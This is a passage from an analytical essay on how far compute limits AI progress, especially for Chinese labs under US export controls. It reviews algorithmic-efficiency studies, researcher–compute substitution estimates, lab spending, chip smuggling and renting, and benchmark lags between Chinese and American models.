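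The other change of this kind was a correction. Labs had followed an early rule of thumb that led them to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and in 2022 researchers showed that a model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. The mistake mattered little for small models but became expensive for large ones. By 2023, correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7. All the other innovations together added only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them as logarithms:

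(ln 352 + ln 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88.

Two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. A factor of 6.5 between that total and Ho's figure of 22,000 remains unexplained.

The figure of 352 is somewhat doubtful because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 23,000 times fewer than V3. Ho objects in the Epoch AI essay that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, over which a small error in either line's slope becomes a large one. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by a quarter in each direction and found that the two algorithmic changes still made up most of the gain. This check makes the estimate more credible, but it doesn't test whether the lines stay straight at larger scales.

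If they are roughly right, a lab confined to small models has gained very little from a decade of research. Tadepalli, using an earlier version of their results, estimates that progress that doesn't depend on scale is about 9 percent a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 26 years to reach the leader's present level. China's large labs are much larger than that, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how much the usual threefold rate depends on the growth of compute.

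The same result makes the historical rate a poor guide to competition between two modern labs. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series would appear to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay constant at a factor of two. American and Chinese labs both use Transformers already, so the largest improvement in the record can't help either of them overtake the other.

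### Gains that need no extra chips

Sanderson and colleagues are more hopeful about what a lab can do without much compute. They divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They tested several on two small versions of GPT-2. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
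|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The methods in the first three rows, which Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-independent, did help small models. The researchers conclude that chip restrictions can't stop all progress, which seems right. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it might be small by the time a lab reached a useful scale. The two compute-dependent methods never rose above 1 at either model size. Their penalty shrank as the model grew, but the experiment didn't test the benefit expected at larger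 sizes. It is hard to conclude more from two model sizes and training runs of 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the usual length.

Sanderson and colleagues also estimate that mixture-of-experts designs improve efficiency by a factor of 7 to 11, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use 2. The 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 with those used to train Meta's Llama 3.1, so it includes the effect of everything else DeepSeek did better. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the 7 more reliable.

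Better training data may be the most useful kind of improvement for a lab with few chips. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of improvements to data gave a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold for model recipes. Filtering text depends more on skill and effort than on a frontier-sized cluster. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/330,000 of what V3's pre-training used, and they suspect that clean data matters less for big models, which have room to absorb a lot of mediocre text. They also think compute-equivalent gain understates the value of work on models. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, which doesn't help a lab without a large cluster.

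A rival that is behind can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Epoch AI essay describes an early example that kept 97 percent of the stronger model's performance using 3 percent of the original training compute. Somebody has to build the stronger model first, so distillation helps a rival follow the leader but can't by itself put the rival ahead.

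### The Transformer was cheap to invent

Barnett finds that a few chips are enough for half of all innovations. This can be true even though Gundlach and colleagues find that a decade of innovation did little for anyone with so few chips, because Barnett measured the compute needed to discover a method and they measured the benefit of using it.

The Transformer, which appears in both studies, accounts for 72 percent of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. It improved efficiency by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and by far more at the scale of 2023. Yet all the experiments in Google's 2017 paper introducing it took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, by Barnett's estimate. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 80,000 times as many. The Google researchers ran each experiment on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single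 H100.

A country short of chips can keep inventing good methods and still fall behind. If its researchers publish their methods, competitors with more compute can use them too, as Rhodium Group pointed out about DeepSeek's, and may gain more from them. Even if the researchers keep their methods secret, their smaller clusters limit how much they gain.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that pays off only at large scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, as sparse attention did for Sanderson and colleagues. A lab that lacks the compute for a large test may then discard the method. Barnett would have missed such cases because he looked only at ideas that survived. This problem matters less to a follower, as long as the leader publishes what worked.

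### How much do private methods matter?

Leading companies now publish much less about how they build their models. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the best labs owe their position to such secrets, a rival with plenty of chips still couldn't match them, and withholding expertise would matter more than withholding chips.

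Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with a regression on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. The regression relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. The release period represents methods shared across the field, while the developer represents whatever one company does better than others with the same compute, which can include private data as well as clever engineering.

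At the frontier, compute explains nearly everything. The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2 percent after correction for guessing, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent. Mertens and colleagues convert the scores to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because a percentage can't rise beyond 100. On that scale the improvement was about 2.5:

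| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than GPT-4.5 achieved, but the model was inefficient even by OpenAI's standards, which offset some of the gain. In general, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier models' performance to compute.

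This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute was estimated by an outsider. By that estimate, it used about 1,200 times as many operations as V3's pre-training, although CSIS judged DeepSeek to be only about half a year behind the American frontier at the time. Either the estimate is too high or OpenAI gained little from the last few-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from the same outside source, and compute was still the main driver of frontier scores. They also left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With ten of them added, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

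Methods matter far more below the frontier than at it. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15 percent on the exam fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Shared and private methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. This is another example of the access effect, which makes it harder for a government to deny a rival modest capabilities.

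Some companies seem to have private advantages. The most efficient developers got as much from their compute as small developers would have got from about 61 times as much. The regression implies a figure of about 7 for Qwen, the models of the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek's figure was only 2.3, which is statistically hard to distinguish from no advantage. This is surprising given DeepSeek's reputation, but it may be because the study counts operations, and several of DeepSeek's best-known efficiency improvements, such as 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling, speed up operations without reducing their number. Efficiency also varies widely among a single developer's models, with a model at the 90th percentile getting 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

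A rival that obtained a leading lab's methods would probably save a lot of compute on small and medium-sized models, but this would do much less to close its gap with the frontier. Private methods do leak, and Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that they were already spreading, mainly through employees who changed companies. A country that can't hire such people has to rediscover the methods, which uses research compute it may not have.

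## How far can more or better researchers replace compute?

A lab that has to rediscover methods can do so with different mixtures of researchers and chips. If it has plenty of chips, it can try most ideas at large scale and keep what works, but if it has few, its researchers can spend longer choosing which ideas to test and designing smaller tests. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute determines how much of a chip shortage extra researchers can make up for.

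### A formula for research effort

Economists often describe such a trade-off with this production function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

F is the lab's effective research effort, K is its research compute, and L is its number of researchers. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to people. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and ρ expresses σ in a form that can be used as an exponent. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). As σ approaches zero, F approaches the smaller of K and L, as in the hypothetical lab that had 100 researchers but chips for only 50 experiments.

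Let K, L and F all equal 1 for the leader, and suppose that γ is 0.5 and the rival has a fifth of the leader's research compute. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the rival's effort is

F = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.2 + 0.5 ÷ L) = 1 ÷ (2.5 + 0.5 ÷ L).

Suppose a rival has a fifth of the leader's compute, and compute and researchers have equal weight in producing research effort. How far extra researchers can make up for the missing compute depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is 0.5, a rival with as many researchers as the leader manages a third of the leader's effort, and even an unlimited number of researchers would raise that to only 40 percent. If σ is 1, the rival can match the leader with five times as many researchers. If σ is 2.58, it needs about 2.2 times as many.

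| σ | Rival's effort with as many researchers as the leader | Researchers needed to match the leader | Effort lost if half the researchers leave | Effort lost if half the remaining chips go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% | 2.2 times as many | 38% | 15% |
| 1 | 45% | 5 times as many | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 33% | No number is enough | 14% | 45% |

The last two columns matter most to a government deciding what to withhold. For a rival that is already short of chips, losing half its researchers does more damage than losing half its remaining chips if σ is 2.58, but much less damage if σ is 0.5.

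Before anyone had estimated σ for frontier AI research, people used a figure from another industry. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an argument by Epoch AI that used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At 0.7, the rival in the example would need more than 100,000 times as many researchers as the leader. But it's hard to see why researchers and compute in an AI lab should substitute for each other to the same degree as labour and capital in a factory.

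### An estimate from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year, and DeepSeek appears only for 2023 and 2024.

They assumed that each lab picks the cheapest mixture of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wants to do. It follows that

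ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The elasticity is therefore the strength of a lab's response to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab with σ = 1 doubles its compute per employee. With σ = 2.58 it uses six times as much, and with σ = 0.5 only 1.4 times as much.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee grew enormously. The regression gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

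Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model. As frontier models grow, an experiment may have to grow too if it is to reveal anything about them. They therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute.

A lab with as much compute for research as for training can repeat its largest run once. The factor x represents how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn enough from a test at a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000 and the lab can run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one full-sized run.

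With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

### Why the two models disagree

Labs have spent a growing share of their money on compute, and the two models interpret this differently. Suppose the price of an operation halves while the largest training run comes to need ten times as many operations. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much. The first model uses the price of an operation, so the labs spent more on something that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute is a good substitute for staff. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose, so the same spending suggests that the labs couldn't do without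 compute.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both models. The first, which uses raw compute, has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it drastically. This favours the second model, which accounts for training compute, unless both are wrong.

The second model has a serious data problem because labs don't publish their research compute. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore the same in all 27 observations, apart from the unknown factor x. This means the regression can't compare labs that ran many experiments with labs that ran few, and can only measure how headcount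 varied with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

The ratio of experimental to training compute is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs, which is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may label the same runs differently, since much of what a company books as training never ends up in a product. An error of this kind does no harm if it is the same every year, because it is absorbed into the constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it is the same.

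The other data are also patchy. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people in operations and product jobs. Company accounts give reliable wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI during its years as a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu filled in the other wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company used each year.

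The higher figure is fragile in Whitfill and Wu's own checks. It drops to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. In the worked example, the rival would then need 2.9 or 7.4 times as many researchers as the leader, respectively, instead of 2.2. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, which seems too generous because 0.89 is below 1 and their original figure is above it. The estimate from the second model never rose above 0.13.

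In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected the compute cost and performance of 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021, and used publication records to estimate the skill of the people who built them. This let them relate results to inputs directly, without assuming that anyone had responded correctly to prices. Their estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1. The models were tiny by present standards, so the finding may not apply to frontier labs.

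The question is still open. Whitfill and Wu, in a 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, call their own earlier findings "inconclusive". In October 2026, Tadepalli wrote only that experimental compute "could be a strong complement to research labor".

### Matching the frontier and following it

The second model probably better describes a rival that wants to match the best AI systems, because that rival has to find out what works at their scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports University of Chicago research that supports this, showing that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

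If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a rival whose research compute stays the same can run only a fifth as many near-frontier experiments after one year. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't change this, because they make the experiments and the frontier run more efficient by the same proportion. If σ is near zero, hiring more researchers can't help such a rival, and losing a few does it little harm, as in the invented lab.

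Better researchers might still help even if more researchers would not. If the rival's team can learn as much from an experiment a fifth the size of the leader's, its x is five times as high, which exactly offsets having a fifth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed and all staff as equally good, so their estimates don't measure the value of a few exceptional people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways around a compute shortage, including better extrapolation from small experiments, cheaper experiments, and progress that needs no experiments. It adds that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, which would help to explain why companies bid so much for certain individuals.

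Skill at extrapolating from small experiments doesn't help with methods whose benefits appear only at large scale. The leader's researchers also extrapolate from small experiments, so this skill narrows the gap only if the rival's researchers are better at it.

The first model is the more reasonable guide for a rival that is content to follow rather than lead. The AI systems it wants to match already exist and stay the same size, while the compute needed to experiment at their scale gets cheaper every year. The rival also knows which approaches have worked.

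But followers haven't been able to skip the experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), two Chinese developers behind the frontier, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Epoch doubts that learning from the leaders could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that knows how a method works needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders keep advancing. The estimate of 2.2 times as many researchers is therefore probably optimistic even for a follower.

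### What American researchers said in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey that asked AI researchers what they lacked. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) ran the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. CSET received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked in AI jobs. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities.

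The respondents valued talent more than compute. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their current project's budget doubled, 52 percent said they would spend the extra money first on researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would spend it first on compute. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked people or data than because they lacked compute, and 43 percent had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute.

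Among respondents, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, a higher share than for any other factor. Only 40 percent strongly agreed that it would do so over the next decade, while 53 percent expected better algorithms to. So far this expectation looks wrong at the frontier, because much of the improvement up to early 2025 came from larger training runs.

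The respondents who used the most compute worried most about having too little of it, and their work most resembles a frontier lab's. The questionnaire's highest category was more than 500,000 chip-hours for a respondent's most compute-intensive project, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the category below. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used more than five times that many chip-hours, on better chips than most researchers had in 2022.

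Everyone else's answers partly reflect choices they had already made. In the AIhub interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita say that academics with little compute had learned to work without it by choosing fields and projects that don't need much. A researcher who gave up on large language models years ago because the university couldn't afford the chips would truthfully report that the current project is short of staff.

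The respondents also lived in a country where anyone with money could buy chips, so their answers describe shortages at ordinary market prices, not those a lab faces under an export ban. Gelles and colleagues write that compute holds back progress on large general models but that this affects a small minority of researchers, though they don't claim to have settled the frontier case. CSET concluded that restricting a rival's access to compute may constrain some kinds of AI research and have less effect on others. American export controls mainly target the kinds of research that compute constrains.

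### How labs divide their money

Company accounts are more recent than the survey and cover frontier AI firms. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Of this, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and development, including training, and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That left $2.9 billion, or 30 percent, for staff and everything else. The figures rest on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year.

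MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Compute made up 57 to 70 percent of total spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to a summary of Epoch's analysis on the investing site Longport. At Z.ai, research and development (R&D) compute alone made up 58 percent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that both Chinese companies, like OpenAI, used most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

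Compute spending also seems to be growing faster than staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

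Under certain conditions, a lab's budget shares show how much its research depends on each input, though the largest expense is not necessarily the binding constraint. A firm that minimizes its costs buys each input until another dollar spent on chips adds as much research as another dollar spent on staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the firm gets 1 percent more of that input. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending at frontier labs, and so put its elasticity at about two-thirds.

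If σ is 1, that figure can replace γ in the worked example, and the rival with a fifth of the compute would then need 25 times as many researchers as the leader, not 5. The computer-vision research that Besiroglu and colleagues studied implies a compute share of only 29 to 44 percent, which would lower the requirement to between 1.9 and 3.5 times as many. The number of researchers needed to make up for missing chips is therefore very uncertain, even if σ is known.

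Reasoning from spending shares fails for a lab under export controls, because the lab can't buy as many chips as it wants. Take a company that would ideally spend half its research budget on compute. If a ban leaves it with a fifth of the chips it wants, bought at the ordinary price, and its staff stays the same, compute falls to 17 percent of its spending even though the chip shortage is holding back its research.

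If the company can get chips by paying five times the ordinary price and adjusts its mix of chips and staff accordingly, compute takes 69 percent of its budget if σ is 0.5, still 50 percent if σ is 1, and 7 percent if σ is 2.58. An analyst would therefore need to know σ to tell from Z.ai's accounts how badly it lacks chips. Even for an unrestricted company, budget shares describe the effect of a small change in either input, and export controls are meant to cause a large one.

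Experiments inside the labs would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If researchers and compute are poor substitutes (a low σ), doubling either alone would help little, but doubling both would help a great deal.

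## What happened when China's access to compute was cut?

Trade policy has provided a cruder test of whether compute is the binding constraint than an experiment inside a lab would. The United States stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, permitted sales of a stronger chip that December, and in November 2026 restricted renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. If compute is the binding constraint, Chinese models should have fallen further behind after each cut and caught up after each delivery. But models take months to train, so the effects come late, and outsiders don't know how much compute each company gained or lost.

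### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese developers can import chips legally, buy smuggled ones, use Chinese ones, or rent computing power in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented computing power abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Chinese chips can't yet replace foreign ones. David Feith, citing the same institute in testimony to Congress, put Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of American capacity.

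ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. The institute's shares would then come to just under 700,000 rented H100s and about 560,000 smuggled ones, but both shares are uncertain. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by over 60 percent, which would make rented chips about 38 percent of the total.

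CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI tries to improve on this by separately estimating the number of chips that leave legitimate supply chains and the number that dealers resell inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

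Mint reports that renting chips requires circuitous arrangements and usually leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips than their well-funded American competitors. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, seems to have tried at least twice. According to ServerNews' *Tencent*, a Japanese company was to supply it with tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips, and in October 2026 reports emerged that Tencent had leased 100,000 from the American company Oracle. Oracle pulled out in November.

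Smuggling has also continued. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. Such efforts suggest that chips were scarce, but they don't show how much the scarcity slowed the models' development.

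### The H20 ban of 2025

When the US government stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, the shortage affected running models more than training them. The H20 does arithmetic slowly but moves data quickly, which suits it to serving users. That summer, Mint reported that slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common. Moonshot AI, a Beijing lab, admitted that its new model Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem. Publishing a model's parameters partly relieves such a shortage, because foreign companies with more chips can then run the model for its users.

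Chinese labs kept releasing strong models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that Grok 4, released four months earlier by Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The two scored 145 and 147 on Epoch's index of capabilities. If the estimates are even roughly right (Epoch labels the one for Grok 4 speculative), Moonshot came close to the American model with less than a hundredth of the training compute. The estimates therefore don't support Mint's explanation that the best-funded Chinese labs still trained on a scale comparable to their Western peers. Moonshot's result is another example of the access effect, perhaps with some help from distillation.

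The H20 ban is a poor test of whether training compute is the binding constraint, because it lasted about three months and removed a chip that few labs would have chosen for a large training run.

### Permission to buy the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included a 25 percent tariff, testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity that American customers received.

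Weeks later, at a conference in Beijing, several leading Chinese developers were pessimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said that American companies devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources." Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, said that chip-manufacturing capacity was the main bottleneck.

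Lin's remark explains how a shortage of chips for serving users can also leave too few for research, since a company that has to keep its customers will take chips away from its experiments. Yao's remark is useful because he had worked on both sides and was well placed to notice if Tencent's main problem had been its people.

But all three companies wanted chips, and Beijing had not yet approved the purchases. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suggestion that the warnings were meant to persuade the government to allow H200 imports. This is plausible, but Tang also had a reason to sound confident, because Zhipu had just sold shares to the public. By June, with a strong new model out, he told Musk that a Chinese lab would match Anthropic's best model even sooner than early 2027. Statements like these are weak evidence in either direction.

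Most of the H200s didn't arrive. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports because it wanted companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending in October 2026, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping.

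The figure of 600,000 chips looks high next to those sales. Sales of $2.4 billion would work out to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so most of the stock, if it exists, must have come from other quarters or other sellers. If the figure is right, Beijing was keeping out chips equal to more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's total compute. A government that thought only compute was holding back its labs would probably have let the chips in. Beijing apparently chose to accept some delay now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later.

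### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score. Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

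The two figures compare different groups of models, so they don't show that the lag fell from seven months to four. The second also looks longer when one measures it another way. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Estimates of the lag differ because progress comes in steps. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag can be measured from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, the model just below it, or a smooth line through them all. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored about 137 in September 2024 and o1 about 143 in December. R1 was therefore one month behind o1, four months after o1-mini, or about two months behind a line rising from o1-mini at Epoch's rate.

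The choice of tests matters even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It used a method from school testing, in which the probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro performed like GPT-5, a model eight months older. On CAISI's ability scale, V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

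On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models only two months older. Much of the difference between that result and CAISI's comes from tests whose questions are not public. V4-Pro scored 97 percent on a well-known mathematics contest, where GPT-5.5 scored 100, but only 44 percent on a private test of translating software into other programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it committed to its tests in advance.

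An independent analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment also found that Chinese models lag, by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

Other measures suggest that the lag was shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later used Epoch's data to place Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

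| Source | Models and tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025, general index | 7 (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026, general index | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026, partly private tests | 8 |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese models up to mid-2026, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle | The same, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
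| Barry | GLM-5.3, 2026, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

A lag in months is at least easier to interpret than a gap in scores. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart. That gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leading models are improving.

None of these measures shows Chinese models falling further behind between early 2025 and the summer of 2026. Compute could still be the binding constraint, because renting and smuggling probably kept China's compute growing. In the earlier worked example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute stayed ten months behind as long as its compute grew at the leader's rate. China's lag on the private tests was close to ten months.

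### The licence rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American controls covered the shipment of chips, and lawyers generally regarded renting them in a third country as legal. A Commerce Department rule extended the controls to remote access from 19 November. Under its main test, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The same applies to companies headquartered in some other countries under American arms embargoes, and to subsidiaries of companies based there.

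Twelve million units is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that many chips, DeepSeek would have needed about five months to pre-train V3 instead of 54 days, and well over a year to pre-train V4-Pro, which used about three times the compute. A lab can therefore still rent enough compute to run useful experiments or reproduce a 2024 model, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

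A lab can't avoid the limit by splitting a large run between sites, because the limit also applies to linked data centres that share work. Going through a middleman doesn't help either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the company that matters is the one that ends up using the compute, and that a supplier whose customer won't answer questions about its clients is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Chips already installed can fall under the rule if a data centre starts using them for Chinese clients.

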